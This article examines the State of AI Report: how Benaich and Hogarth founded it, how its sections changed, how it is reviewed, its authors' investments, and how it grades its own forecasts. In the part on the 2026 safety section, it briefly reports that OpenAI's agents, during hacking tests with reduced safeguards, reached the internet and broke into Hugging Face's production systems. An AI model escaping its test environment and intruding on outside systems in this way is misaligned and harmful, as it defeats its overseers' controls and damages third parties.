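# The State of AI Report: how Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth started it and how it is made

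## The 2018 launch and the report's sections since then

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck about artificial intelligence. Each edition covers roughly the past twelve months of AI research, business and politics (and, since 2022, safety), and ends with a few forecasts for the next twelve. Two investors, Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, started it in June 2018 and wrote it together until 2022. Since 2023 Benaich has produced it with Air Street Capital, his venture capital firm, which invests in AI companies. The ninth edition came out on 8 October 2026.

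The slides are meant more for reading than for presenting. A typical slide has a headline that states a finding, followed by a chart or a few lines of explanation, and editions range from 114 to 313 slides. Anyone may reuse the material with credit under a Creative Commons licence. On the State of AI website, Benaich claims that the report is independent and is the most widely read annual report on progress in AI. He also stresses that outside experts review the drafts and that anyone can look up how past forecasts turned out.

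### Two investors and a Google Doc

Benaich trained as a biologist and did a PhD at Cambridge on genes that might cause cancer to spread. He left research for venture capital in 2013, and about a year later he was backing companies that used machine learning (software that learns from data). Hogarth studied engineering at Cambridge, where his master's project was a computer vision system for classifying breast cancer biopsies. He then co-founded and ran Songkick, a concert service with 17 million monthly users. The first deck, *State of AI* (2018), describes him as an angel investor (someone who puts his own money into young companies) with stakes in more than 30 startups. Both men therefore had a financial interest in the field from the start, and they listed the companies concerned at the end of the deck.

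Benaich recalled in a late-2022 Zeta Alpha interview, *Nathan Benaich*, that he and Hogarth met in about 2017. Hogarth was following the geopolitics of AI and soon afterwards wrote "AI Nationalism", a widely read essay on governments that were starting to treat AI as a national asset. Benaich liked digging into research papers, and both were fans of Mary Meeker.

Meeker, a Morgan Stanley analyst who became a venture capitalist, published a free slide deck called *Internet Trends* almost every year from 1995 to 2019. Its many charts showed who was using the internet, what they did there and who earned money from it. People in the technology business read it as a yearly review.

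Benaich saw plenty of news and noise about AI, but no standard open document that explained the main ideas and took a view on them. So he and Hogarth began collecting material in a Google Doc, some of it from a newsletter Benaich was already writing. They then made slides, which they deliberately left a bit rough so that nobody would mistake the report for professional marketing.

This is one founder's account, four years after the event. The part about Meeker is easy to confirm, though: Benaich and Hogarth thank her "for the inspiration" on one of the last slides of the 2018 deck. Readers saw the resemblance too. Clifford, in *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, a newsletter, recommended the deck as "Mary Meeker-style". (Matt Clifford is a co-founder of Entrepreneur First, which invests in startups, and he mentioned in passing that six of its companies were in the deck.)

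Benaich told Zeta Alpha that he wanted the report to be credible to someone at OpenAI or DeepMind, two of the leading AI labs, and just as credible to a politician or a corporate executive. A politician may need a definition of "algorithm" that an AI researcher doesn't.

### The first deck

The first edition, dated 29 June 2018, has 156 slides. Benaich and Hogarth introduced it as "a compilation of the most interesting things we've seen".

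Because the audience was mixed, Benaich and Hogarth defined ten terms on two slides near the front. Some were basic, like "algorithm" and "model", while others came from the debates of the time, like "transfer learning" and "good old fashioned AI", the symbolic approach that researchers had largely given up on in the 1990s. The list left out "natural language processing", the branch of AI that works with text. Two years later, they added it along with "computer vision" and dropped "good old fashioned AI".

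After that come four sections on the state of the field, then the predictions and a short conclusion.

The research section was about technical breakthroughs and what they made possible. It started with transfer learning, which means reusing a model trained on one task for another, so that the second task needs less data. The example was a Google image network that researchers first trained on everyday pictures, then retrained on 129,450 clinical images of 2,032 skin diseases. It beat 21 Stanford dermatologists at picking out dangerous lesions. The section then covered chips, systems that learn games by trial and error, biased models, and altered images that make a vision system mistake a panda for a gibbon.

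Looking back at the early editions, Air Street Press, the firm's publishing arm, suggested that the boom in generative AI wouldn't have surprised loyal readers, because transfer between language tasks was already producing good results in 2018. That is generous to the first deck, because its transfer-learning slides are about images. Language models that learn from large collections of text and then adapt to many tasks became a main story only in the second edition, though that was still before the boom.

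For the talent section, Benaich and Hogarth asked how many people could do AI work, who employed them and what they cost. They relied heavily on other people's figures. Element AI, for example, had estimated that 22,000 researchers and engineers worldwide had PhDs, and that 5,000 researchers were "high-level". Press reports put DeepMind's staff costs at $138 million for 400 employees, or $345,000 each.

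The industry section covers the big technology companies first and then a long list of applications, from drug discovery and warehouses to crop picking and satellite data. For most of these applications, Benaich and Hogarth ask "why now?" and where machine learning is being used effectively. The politics section covers public opinion, jobs and geopolitics, including two American opinion surveys, trials of basic income, the new national AI strategies of China, France and others, and US moves to block foreign purchases of chip companies. They say it is hard to tell how much of the change in the American labour market was due to automation, and name offshoring, weaker unions and demographic shifts among the other possible causes.

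The main part of the deck ends with eight predictions for the next twelve months. Some are loose, such as "a significant research breakthrough" from a lab in China. Others include a number, such as Chinese and American buyers acquiring European machine learning companies worth more than $5 billion in total.

#### What the 6.3% counted

Much of the deck consists of a headline and one figure, so readers have to work out what each figure measures. One slide in the talent section, for example, is titled "Talent concentration: 6.3% of 2017 ICML papers had a Google/DeepMind author". ICML is the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main places where researchers in the field publish. The count came from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Benaich and Hogarth credited by his Twitter handle and who later reviewed the 2020 edition.

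The figure, 6.3%, is the share of papers accepted by the conference in 2017 that had at least one author from Google or its sister company DeepMind. A paper by one DeepMind researcher and seven university professors counts as much as a paper written entirely by DeepMind's staff.

The 6.3% figure measures how often Google authors appeared in work published at one conference in one year. It is a reasonable sign of influence, but it does not show that Google employed 6.3% of the world's AI researchers. Multiplying it by Element AI's 22,000 would therefore give a meaningless number (about 1,400). The words "talent concentration" in the slide's title make that mistake easy, and the title has no caveat. The website's page on the edition, *State of AI Report 2018*, now states that the figure did not count the AI workforce and could not show how many authors worked only for Google or DeepMind.

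### Nine editions

The first eight page counts in the table come from Air Street Capital's *State of AI Report*, an index of the whole series. The 2026 count comes from PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum.

| Edition | Published | Authors | Slides | Sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29 June 2018 | Benaich and Hogarth | 156 | Research, Talent, Industry, Politics, Predictions |
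| 2019 | 28 June 2019 | Benaich and Hogarth | 136 | Research, Talent, Industry, Politics, China, Predictions |
| 2020 | 1 October 2020 | Benaich and Hogarth | 177 | Research, Talent, Industry, Politics, Predictions |
| 2021 | 12 October 2021 | Benaich and Hogarth | 188 | Research, Talent, Industry, Politics, Predictions |
| 2022 | 11 October 2022 | Benaich and Hogarth, with two others | 114 | Research, Industry, Politics, Safety, Predictions |
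| 2023 | 12 October 2023 | Benaich and Air Street Capital | 163 | Research, Industry, Politics, Safety, Predictions |
| 2024 | 10 October 2024 | Benaich and Air Street Capital | 213 | Research, Industry, Politics, Safety, Predictions |
| 2025 | 9 October 2025 | Benaich and Air Street Capital | 313 | Research, Industry, Politics, Safety, Survey, Predictions |
| 2026 | 8 October 2026 | Benaich and Air Street Capital | 244 | Research, industry, politics, safety and predictions; nine topics on the website |

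The report's own records are inconsistent in places. In a reference list for the series in *State of AI Report*, Benaich omits the China section from the 2019 listing and names only himself and Hogarth as authors for 2022, although that year's deck credits four producers.

### What changed, and why

#### China in, China out

Benaich (2019) announced the second edition in his newsletter as "back by popular demand" and asked readers to suggest research and companies for it. That edition added a section on China, which brought together research, hardware and deployment there. The 2018 report had spread its material on China across other sections, with surveillance cameras under industry, and the government's plan for 2030 and $260 billion of yearly chip imports under politics.

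Benaich and Hogarth's *State of AI Report 2019*, the website's page on that edition, describes the China section as a look at both the country's visible progress and its dependence on others. Research output and factory automation were growing, but China still ran a trade deficit in semiconductors. One slide covered patents, which lapse unless the holder keeps paying fees. Chinese applicants filed a great many, but holders had abandoned 91% of design patents and 61% of utility models, another kind of patent, within five years. The number of filings alone is therefore a poor measure of how valuable the inventions are.

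The separate section on China lasted one year. The third edition, Hogarth and Benaich's *State of AI Report* (2020), again covered China under the other headings. Its talent summary, for instance, notes the contribution of researchers educated in China to leading papers.

#### From June to October

The report moved from June to October with the 2020 edition, and every edition since has appeared between the 1st and the 12th of that month. Hogarth and Benaich did not explain the change in their introduction to the deck, but the pandemic may have been the reason. The move left fifteen months between the second and third editions, so they graded most of their twelve-month forecasts from 2019 about three months late.

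The description of the politics section also changed in 2020, when "regulation of AI" replaced public opinion. The 2018 description had listed public opinion, the economy and geopolitics. Opinion surveys had filled a good part of that first politics section, and governments had since started to act.

#### Safety in, talent out

The biggest rearrangement came in 2022, when the authors added a section on safety and dropped the one on talent.

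They defined the new section as "identifying and mitigating catastrophic risks" from highly capable future systems. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of safety. The research section had covered biased models and fooled image classifiers since 2018, and under this definition those topics could stay there.

Air Street Press says this took until the fifth edition because, apart from a small group of dedicated researchers, the industry was mostly not interested in these questions before then. In the first years, public debate was about automated decisions and biased algorithms, and companies responded with internal ethics boards.

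That is a fair description of the industry but a weaker reason to leave a subject out of a report, since a lack of interest in a serious risk could also be a reason to write about it. Benaich and Hogarth had already begun to do so in the 2021 edition. They counted the people at selected organisations who worked on long-term alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend, and found very few. According to Air Street Press, the published headcounts upset several technology companies, but none would supply a more accurate, higher number. The 2022 edition therefore gave a separate section to a subject they were already following. It came out shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and before the loud public dispute about existential risk in 2023.

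The report dropped its talent section between the 2021 and 2022 editions. Hogarth and Benaich's *State of AI Report* (2021) lists "supply, demand and concentration of talent" among its sections, while the list by Benaich, Hogarth and colleagues (2022) goes straight from research to industry. Neither list includes a reason, but length probably had something to do with it. Benaich told Zeta Alpha that they had tried to keep the 2022 edition to about a hundred slides, and it ended up at 114, down from 188. They also had a new section to fit in. Some of the talent material survived elsewhere in the report, and the 2022 edition still compares how many papers American and Chinese institutions produce.

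#### Hogarth leaves

In June 2023 the British government appointed Hogarth to chair its Foundation Model Taskforce, a new body to research the safety of advanced AI. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. Air Street Press says Hogarth's partnership with Benaich ended because of the job, and calls the 2023 edition "a Team Air Street production".

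Othmane Sebbouh helped with the 2021 and 2022 editions of the report, and Nitarshan Rajkumar joined for 2022. In the launch letter for the next edition, *Welcome to the State of AI Report* (Air Street Press, 2023), Benaich thanked Sebbouh, Corina Gurau and Alex Chalmers.

The 2023 deck describes its sections in the same words as the 2022 deck, except for the year of the forecasts under review. The report's authorship changed more. Until 2022, two investors with separate portfolios produced it together, and since then one investor and his firm have produced it.

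The 2023 edition was the sixth, although some accounts make it sound like the fifth because it came out five years after the first. Air Street Press marked "five years since our first edition" by going back through 934 slides, the total for the six editions from 2018 to 2023.

#### The survey, and a different way in

From 2022 to 2024 the report kept the same sections while the deck nearly doubled in length. The *State of AI Report 2025* then added a survey on how people use AI at work and in their private lives, which more than 1,200 people answered. Of these, 92% reported that AI had made them more productive, though Benaich notes that they were engaged, highly educated users and not a sample of the general public. At 313 slides, that edition is the longest so far.

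The 2026 edition is shorter, at 244. PyTorchKR still describes the report as a review of research, industry, politics and safety with forecasts at the end, but the website now also groups the material into nine topics. The 2025 edition has ten, including the survey. Benaich doesn't mention a second survey in his summary of the new edition, *State of AI Report 2026*. He starts with the race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then covers agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), robotics, science, the business of running models, data centres and government control, followed by safety and nine forecasts.

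Air Street Capital has also built topic pages of this kind for all the old editions. The pages make those editions easier to search but can mislead anyone interested in the report's history. For example, part of the 2021 edition appears under "AI safety" on the website, although that year's deck had no such section.

The contents of the safety section have changed more than its name. In 2022 it was about what highly capable systems might do one day. In 2026 Benaich began with a real incident. During internal tests of hacking ability, with safeguards reduced, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

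## How an edition is compiled, reviewed and kept independent

Benaich reads about AI every day, and an edition starts with the links he saves. He told Zeta Alpha in late 2022 that he finds them in his inbox, on Twitter and in conversations with people in the field. Once a month he turns the most important ones into a newsletter, so by the summer he has sorted most of a year's news. In June or July he and his colleagues open a Google Doc and sketch the main events for each section.

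They make more slides than they need and usually cut 30 to 50% of them. The 2022 edition had 114 slides, so at that rate the draft would have had roughly 160 to 230. Benaich said that the selection is editorial and that they don't promise to cover everything. A topic missing from an edition may have been cut from the draft.

Shortly after ChatGPT came out, Zeta Alpha also asked him which parts of the work a language model could take over. He thought it could probably summarise the setup, experiments and main findings of research papers, leaving him to judge how influential the work was. Air Street Press later said it had gone back through the old slides for its retrospective "without LLM assistance".

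By 2026 Air Street Capital was advertising some of the work as a temporary job. A remote research assistant would work about 30 days between July and September for a fixed fee of up to $3,000, researching the year's developments, building charts and slides, checking facts and coordinating the peer review. The same person could therefore make slides and check them, while working for the report's author. Applications closed on 28 July, ten weeks before publication. Benaich wrote in his launch essay of "revisions right up to the last minute", and outside reviewers can't check changes he makes after they have read the draft.

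### What peer review means here

Benaich told Zeta Alpha that he looks for reviewers who build things or have a good influence on the field, whether in industry, startups or academia. The reviewers check for glaring gaps, factual mistakes and unintended misrepresentations, and challenge the authors' interpretations. If some reviewers object to an interpretation but the authors still think it is correct, it stays in.

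Benaich picks the report's reviewers, thanks them publicly and makes the final decision on every slide. At a scientific journal, an editor picks the reviewers, who are usually anonymous, and can reject the paper if the authors don't answer the reviewers' objections.

The reviewers know the subject. Andrej Karpathy was running Tesla's AI work when he reviewed the 2020 edition. Air Street Press (2025) thanked 17 reviewers by name when it launched that year's edition, along with three collaborators. It didn't list their employers, but several are well known in the field. Neel Nanda and David Stutz worked at Google DeepMind, Xander Davies worked at the UK AI Security Institute, and Philippe Schwaller was a chemistry professor at EPFL in Lausanne. In his 2026 launch essay, Benaich thanked the peer reviewers as a group.

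Some of these reviewers work for labs that the deck compares with each other. A DeepMind researcher can check whether a slide describes a DeepMind paper correctly, but may be less suited to judge whether DeepMind is ahead of OpenAI. The list of names also doesn't show who read which of the 313 slides, or which objections Benaich overruled. The deck probably has fewer technical errors because these people read it, but that doesn't mean they agree with its opinions.

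### The report's own data

Most of the numbers in the deck come from other people, but Benaich told Zeta Alpha that he particularly likes original data when people in the field share a hunch and nobody has the numbers to confirm it. This is a good way to find interesting questions, but readers who already share the hunch may be quick to accept the answer.

#### Counting safety researchers

The 2022 edition put the number of safety researchers at large AI labs at about 300, according to Air Street Capital's summary. This estimate depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. Someone who tests a chatbot for insulting answers, for example, works on safety in the everyday sense but may not work on alignment or catastrophic risk. The 2021 count covered only long-term alignment at selected organisations, so comparing the two wouldn't show how fast the field grew.

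According to Air Street Press, the companies that complained about the report's headcounts never supplied a higher number. This is only weak evidence that the estimates were right, because even a company with a higher number might not tell outsiders how many people work on each team.

A rough figure was still useful because the labs knew the real number and the public didn't. Even if the true number had been 200 or 500, safety research would still have been a small field. But the estimate is too rough to rank the labs or detect a modest change from year to year.

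#### Chips named in research papers

Zeta Alpha, the company that interviewed Benaich, also runs a searchable index of open AI papers. It and the report's team launched the Compute Index for the 2022 edition, according to Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024*. The Compute Index tracks which chips researchers name in their papers and how many chips are in large data centres.

For the first half, Zeta Alpha counts the papers that cite each kind of chip, such as NVIDIA's A100 or Google's TPU. The team reasons that researchers adopt hardware early, so their papers hint at what industry will use later. Air Street Press' *State of AI Compute Index v4 (June 2025)* (2025) put the total for 2024 at nearly 49,000 papers. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects 49,339 mentions for 2026, of which 44,715 (about 91%) are of NVIDIA chips.

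The 91% is NVIDIA's share among AI papers that name a chip, although the title of the post on the 2024 figures suggests that it covers all AI papers. Many papers never name one, especially if the authors used a model or computing power over the internet. A mention counts the same whether the authors used one chip for an afternoon or a thousand for a month.

The largest gap in the paper counts is the work that AI labs don't publish. Mentions of Google's TPUs are on course to fall by 7% in 2026, even though Google relies on them for its own models. Apple's chips have a projected 998 mentions, compared with 472 for those of AMD, a major maker of data-centre chips. Air Street Press thinks this is probably because people run models on their Macs, and it acknowledges that paper counts are a poor measure of what happens inside closed labs. The numbers for chip startups are tiny (Groq's 264 is the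 highest), and the startups' own employees often co-wrote the papers.

The 2026 figures are also partly a forecast. The July update used actual counts up to 1 June and projected the other seven months. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) now uses actual counts up to 1 September. An extra analysis from 2025 is less reliable. The team used a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to label 6,356 papers by topic, then looked for topics associated with particular chips. They kept any pairing that appeared in at least three papers, which is a very low threshold.

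The index is better at showing change among researchers who publish. Mentions of NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips are set to more than double in 2026, to 9,823, as machines installed in 2024 and 2025 finally appear in papers. Readers can check these counts because Air Street Capital and Zeta Alpha let them look up the papers that mention a given chip.

The data-centre half of the index depends on what owners disclose. State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026) gives exact figures for national supercomputers but estimates or announced plans for large private companies. The biggest entry for installed Grace-Blackwell chips, a recent NVIDIA design, is the 550,000 at Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre. That figure comes from a post on X by Elon Musk, who runs the company, and is more than five times the 100,128 such chips the index had counted as installed worldwide in July.

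Air Street Press announced in July that the count had passed 100,000, partly because a 13,800-chip cluster belonging to the French company Mistral had gone live. By October the team had moved the cluster back to "installing", since nobody had confirmed that it was running. Without it, the July total would have been 86,328. The team was right to make the correction, which readers can spot only because the team publishes its sources.

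#### The practitioner survey

About 1,200 people answered the survey in the 2025 edition. Air Street Press reported in its launch letter that 95% of them used AI at work or at home and that 76% paid for it with their own money. Anyone with the link could answer the questionnaire, and Air Street Press invited readers of the letter to do so.

People who follow an AI newsletter are more likely to use AI than people who don't, and those who answer a survey about it are probably keener still. A random sample of 1,200 people would give most percentages to within about three points, but that margin doesn't apply when respondents choose themselves. Surveying 12,000 readers of the same newsletter would not fix this problem.

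In a blog post titled *The State of AI Report 2025*, Dubach (2025) objected to the statement that "95% of professionals" use AI, which is false of professionals in general. Air Street Press wrote "AI practitioners" in its own letter, which is closer to the truth. But it also wrote that "productivity gains are real", which the survey can't establish because it asked people whether AI had made them more productive and didn't measure their work.

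Another objection came from a reader, who commented under a Compute Index post by Air Street Press (2025) that nobody should draw conclusions from the survey because the wording and construction of its questions went against good practice. The team replied that it had wanted an informal snapshot of the community and had modelled many questions on other industry surveys. It agreed that better construction leads to better data and asked the reader for suggestions.

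A second reader asked where the respondents lived. Benaich now acknowledges on the edition's web page that they were geographically concentrated. The survey can show how keen users work with AI and what gets in their way. A problem that even they complain about is probably worth looking into.

### Independence and the authors' investments

The State of AI website contrasts the report with "vendor-sponsored reports", and Air Street Capital says that no AI vendor or lab sponsors it. This matters because a company that sells AI software to hospitals, for example, has an obvious reason to publish a report that finds hospitals need more of it.

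The report's publisher is a venture capital firm that makes money when the AI companies it invests in do well. Some companies also contribute data to the report, and Air Street Press thanks them for it. In 2022, Zeta Alpha asked Benaich whether the report was valuable to his investing or still a labour of love. He said it was a labour of love that helps him organise his thoughts and contribute to a community he has learned from. It can be both, because the report is also good publicity among founders whose companies he may want to invest in.

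#### What the authors disclosed

Benaich and Hogarth declared their conflicts of interest on one of the last slides of the 2018 report. Personally or through funds, they were investors in or advisers to 18 companies whose work they cited. Ten were startups: Accelerated Dynamics, Avidbots, GTN.ai, Kheiron Medical, LabGenius, Mapillary, Optimal Labs, Ravelin, Tractable and TwentyBN. The other eight were Alphabet, NVIDIA, Facebook, Microsoft, Intel, Baidu, Amazon and Alibaba.

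It's a good list, but it doesn't give amounts or show which author held what. It also comes very late in the deck. On an early slide, Benaich and Hogarth called teaching AI common sense with labelled videos of people handling objects "a promising approach". One of their examples was the Something-Something dataset, which TwentyBN had built. The approach may well have deserved the praise, and the same slide includes datasets from other groups, but readers only learned more than a hundred slides later that at least one author had a tie to TwentyBN.

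*The Year AI Went Industrial*, an article about the 2025 edition in The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Benaich "acknowledges unspecified conflicts of interest". On the author slide at the front of the deck, Benaich (2025) introduces himself as a partner in a firm "investing in AI-first companies" (*2025年人工智能现状报告*, a copy of the deck on a Chinese research site). Readers can tell from this what kind of conflict to expect, but the slide doesn't identify which companies in the deck he has backed.

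In its launch letter for that edition, Air Street Press praised a protein model from Profluent, a biotech company, without mentioning any stake in it. A year later Benaich called Profluent "my portfolio company". If Benaich's firm had already invested by 2025, someone who read only the letter wouldn't have known.

Benaich was more open in the 2026 launch essay, where he named Profluent in the part on science and Sereact, Wayve, Black Forest Labs and Odyssey in the part on robotics. These disclosures are easier to use than the 2018 slide because they appear where he discusses the companies' fields, but they are less complete. He wrote of "companies like" the last four, which implies there are others, and the essay doesn't list shares in public companies such as NVIDIA.

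#### Does investing help?

Benaich presents these investments as a source of knowledge. He expects rapid progress in robotics soon, and writes that he can see it happening through the companies he has backed. He also describes seeing progress in protein design "first hand" at Profluent. An investor may indeed hear about a failed experiment or a difficult customer long before anyone publishes a paper, while someone with no stake in the industry might never hear about it.

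However, he gets this close view mainly of companies he has already invested in. In the same essay he describes new systems from Wayve and Odyssey, and the Odyssey results come from the company's own experiments. He also covers Skild, a robotics company outside his portfolio, and reports its test results in more detail. The essay is therefore more than an advertisement for his portfolio, but readers can't see which other companies he might have picked.

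Dubach warned that a report by an AI investor "obviously comes with a lot of bias", but the example in that post, the 95% survey figure, is a sampling problem. A university with no investments would have had the same problem if it had recruited people the same way.

The 2026 launch essay has a better example. Benaich uses data from the firm Standard Metrics to compare companies built around AI with companies that added AI to existing software. Among those with $1 million to $20 million in yearly revenue, the companies built around AI grew by 256% at the 75th percentile, against 90% for the others. He says this doesn't show that adopting AI causes faster growth, "but I suspect that it does". He may be right, but his firm invests in AI-first companies and benefits if other investors agree, so his suspicion deserves less weight than his caveat.

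## The yearly forecasts and how they are graded

Every edition ends with six to ten forecasts for the next twelve months, and the authors grade them in the following edition. A forecast is a hit ("YES" in the decks) if it came true, a miss ("NO") if it didn't, and a partial ("~") if the general direction was right but some condition failed, for example because the event was smaller than predicted or a different company was behind it. The decks give a line or two of evidence for each grade.

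By its 2026 edition, the State of AI Report had made 78 forecasts and graded 69 of them. Its website gives the grades by year. Each row in the table below covers one edition's forecasts. The strict hit rate counts only hits, while the half-credit rate also counts each partial as half a hit.

| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
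| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

Overall, 33 of 69 forecasts were hits, a strict hit rate of 48%. Another 13 were partial hits. Counting each of these as half a hit raises the rate to 57% (39.5/69), and counting each as a full hit raises it to 67% (46/69).

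An earlier version of the State of AI Report scorecard counted each partial as a full hit. It showed 66% "with partial credit" for the first 59 forecasts, which included 31 hits and 8 partials, and (31 + 8)/59 is 66%. In July 2026 Air Street Capital gave 59% for the same forecasts because it counted each partial as half a hit. The accuracy page now uses half credit too.

The method matters most for the 2025 forecasts, which score 20%, 45% or 70% depending on how much a partial counts. There may be so many partials because some of these forecasts had two conditions, and a partial is the natural grade when only one is met. One forecast, for example, was that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from AI agents and that advertising spending on such agents would reach $5 billion.

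Most of the other differences between years are too small to mean much. The 2019 edition made only six forecasts, so one forecast changes its strict hit rate by 17 points.

### A hit, a miss and a forecast that came true late

Less than three weeks before the 2020 edition came out, NVIDIA agreed to buy Arm, whose chip designs are in nearly all smartphones. Benaich and Hogarth predicted that NVIDIA would not complete the purchase. As State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* recounts, NVIDIA and Arm's owner, SoftBank, called off the deal in February 2022 because of regulatory problems. The forecast was clearly right, but the deal ended sixteen months after it was made, too late for the 2021 edition to include the outcome.

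In 2024, the State of AI Report predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off as companies struggled to find enough customers. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, of which one company, Figure, raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion. State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* explains that the forecast confused whether the robots would work commercially with whether investors would wait to find out. Investors were willing to invest on the chance that the robots might work. The report's team still thinks its doubts about the robots could turn out to be right, but the forecast was about investment, so it counts as a miss.

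In 2018, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China within a year. They graded the forecast a miss in 2019, but it had come true by 2022, when chips were at the centre of American export controls. Something similar happened to a 2023 forecast that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model.

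The State of AI Report says that its misses are more often about timing than direction, and that a one-year deadline should penalize forecasts that are too early. This is the right rule because many plausible things happen eventually, so a forecaster with no deadline could hardly be proved wrong.

### Results by topic

In July 2026 the State of AI Report also sorted its forecasts from 2018 to 2024 by topic. With half credit, industry did best at 75%, followed by research at 63%, hardware at 44%, and geopolitics and investment at 38% each. The report concludes that its forecasts are better at predicting what the technology and its builders will do than what dealmakers and governments will do within a year.

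The samples are very small, though. Geopolitics and investment had four forecasts each, and if one geopolitics miss had been a hit, the geopolitics score would have been 63% instead of 38%. The part about governments is also doubtful, because the six policy forecasts scored 67%, slightly better than research. Biology, safety and media also scored 67%, on three forecasts each.

The three weakest topics, hardware, geopolitics and investment, together scored 41% on 16 forecasts, against 67% on the other 41. Pooling them makes the pattern a little more convincing, but anyone who groups the worst results after seeing them will find a gap. The topic table also covers only 57 of the 59 forecasts, leaving out one hit and one miss.

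### Grades that don't fit the original wording

Most of the grades in the 2023 and 2024 decks are easy to accept. Several others look too generous next to the original forecasts.

In the 2018 deck, Benaich and Hogarth predicted that a major research institution would "go dark" and stop publishing key work "due to geopolitical concerns". They later gave the forecast credit, citing MIRI and GPT-2. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small AI safety organisation, had decided to keep most of its new research private by default, and OpenAI had at first held back the full version of its language model GPT-2. The forecast deserves partial credit at most, because neither organisation acted mainly out of concern about rivalry between countries. MIRI was worried about speeding up the development of dangerous AI, and OpenAI was worried about people using the model to produce fake news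 and spam. OpenAI also still published a paper and a smaller version of the model.

#### The song in the top ten

The State of AI Report 2023 predicted that an AI-generated song would break into the top ten of the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, or into Spotify's Top Hits 2024. Air Street Capital graded this prediction correct in the 2024 report. As evidence, it said this had "already happened last year" with "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd, and that another AI song had reached number 27 in Germany.

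Judged by these two songs, the forecast was wrong. "Heart on My Sleeve" came out in April 2023, six months too early to count, and never entered the Hot 100 because streaming services removed it within days. The other song charted in the wrong country and 17 places too low.

#### "Acquires" or "acquires or builds"

Another forecast in Air Street Capital's 2023 deck was that a large AI company, such as OpenAI, "acquires an inference-focused AI chip company". Inference means running a model after its training is finished. The 2024 deck words the same forecast as "acquires or builds" and grades it a hit.

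Their evidence didn't include an acquisition. They wrote that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly raising money "to do this", and that Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were still building their own chips. But Google was already on its third generation of AI chips in 2018, according to the first State of AI deck, so if building chips is enough, the forecast was true years before they made it.

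The change also contradicts the authors' own rules. They say on the State of AI Report website that the original wording is "never edited after publication", and Benaich (2023) promises on the site's page for the 2023 edition, *State of AI Report 2023*, that the archive keeps it. The 2023 deck still has the original words, but readers would have to compare it with the 2024 deck to notice the difference.

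A play-money prediction market, *Will a large AI company (e.g. OpenAI) acquire an inference-focused AI chip company*, also preserves the forecast's original wording. At one point traders gave the forecast a 31% chance. They were betting on the report's own grade, so a trader who correctly believed that nobody had bought a chip company could still lose if the report graded the forecast as correct.

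#### Ten times more data

One 2022 forecast was that someone would train a leading language model on ten times more data than DeepMind's Chinchilla. The 2023 deck grades this as a hit too, because OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (pieces of text), compared with 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla, but it acknowledges that this isn't certain. Even if the reported number is correct, it is only 9.3 times Chinchilla's. By the report's own definition, the forecast would then be a partial, because OpenAI approached the threshold but didn't cross it.

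Regrading the song and the chip company as misses and the training data as a partial would leave 30 hits and 14 partials. The strict hit rate would fall from 48% to 43%, and the half-credit rate from 57% to 54%. These changes are small overall but matter for single years. The 2023 edition would have three hits out of ten instead of five.

Some other grades depend on what a word means. The State of AI Report predicted in 2022 that investors would put more than $100 million into "dedicated AI Alignment organisations", and later counted money for Anthropic as a hit. Anthropic does a lot of alignment research, but it also builds and sells models, so readers may disagree about whether it is "dedicated". In 2023 the report supported the grade with an investment of up to $4 billion that September, but the website now cites $450 million from that May.

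### Grading their own forecasts

The authors grade their own forecasts, and high grades make them look better. They acknowledge this. State of AI Report tells readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion" and says that every grade is published with a reason so that anyone who finds it too generous can disagree.

This answer is good but incomplete. The song's grade is easy to dispute because the report gives its evidence, but publishing reasons doesn't correct a grade. None of the four disputed grades above required inside knowledge to spot. An outsider who graded the forecasts from their original wording before publication would probably have caught most of them.

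Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviewed the authors' grades for their 2024 forecasts in *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025). He called their score of five out of ten "tough but fair" and quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who thought they could have given themselves seven or eight. Mowshowitz trusted the authors enough to set up prediction markets on their next ten forecasts and let their grades decide the results.

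That praise is for one year's grades, and the two most doubtful hits are from the year before. Mowshowitz listed five of the grades he reviewed as "yes" and five as "no", and Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* also gave the score as 5/10. The website's table now has five hits, two partials and three misses for that edition. Mowshowitz may have counted two partials in the deck as "no", or the authors may have later changed two misses to partials. They say they never quietly revise a verdict, so it would help if they published a dated list of changes.

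### Is 48% good?

The State of AI Report objects to comparing its strict hit rate of 48% with a coin flip, because most of its forecasts are about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. It says it could easily score higher by predicting that nothing unusual will happen. The coin flip is indeed the wrong comparison, because someone who forecasts events that each have a 10% chance of happening within a year is doing extremely well if half of them happen.

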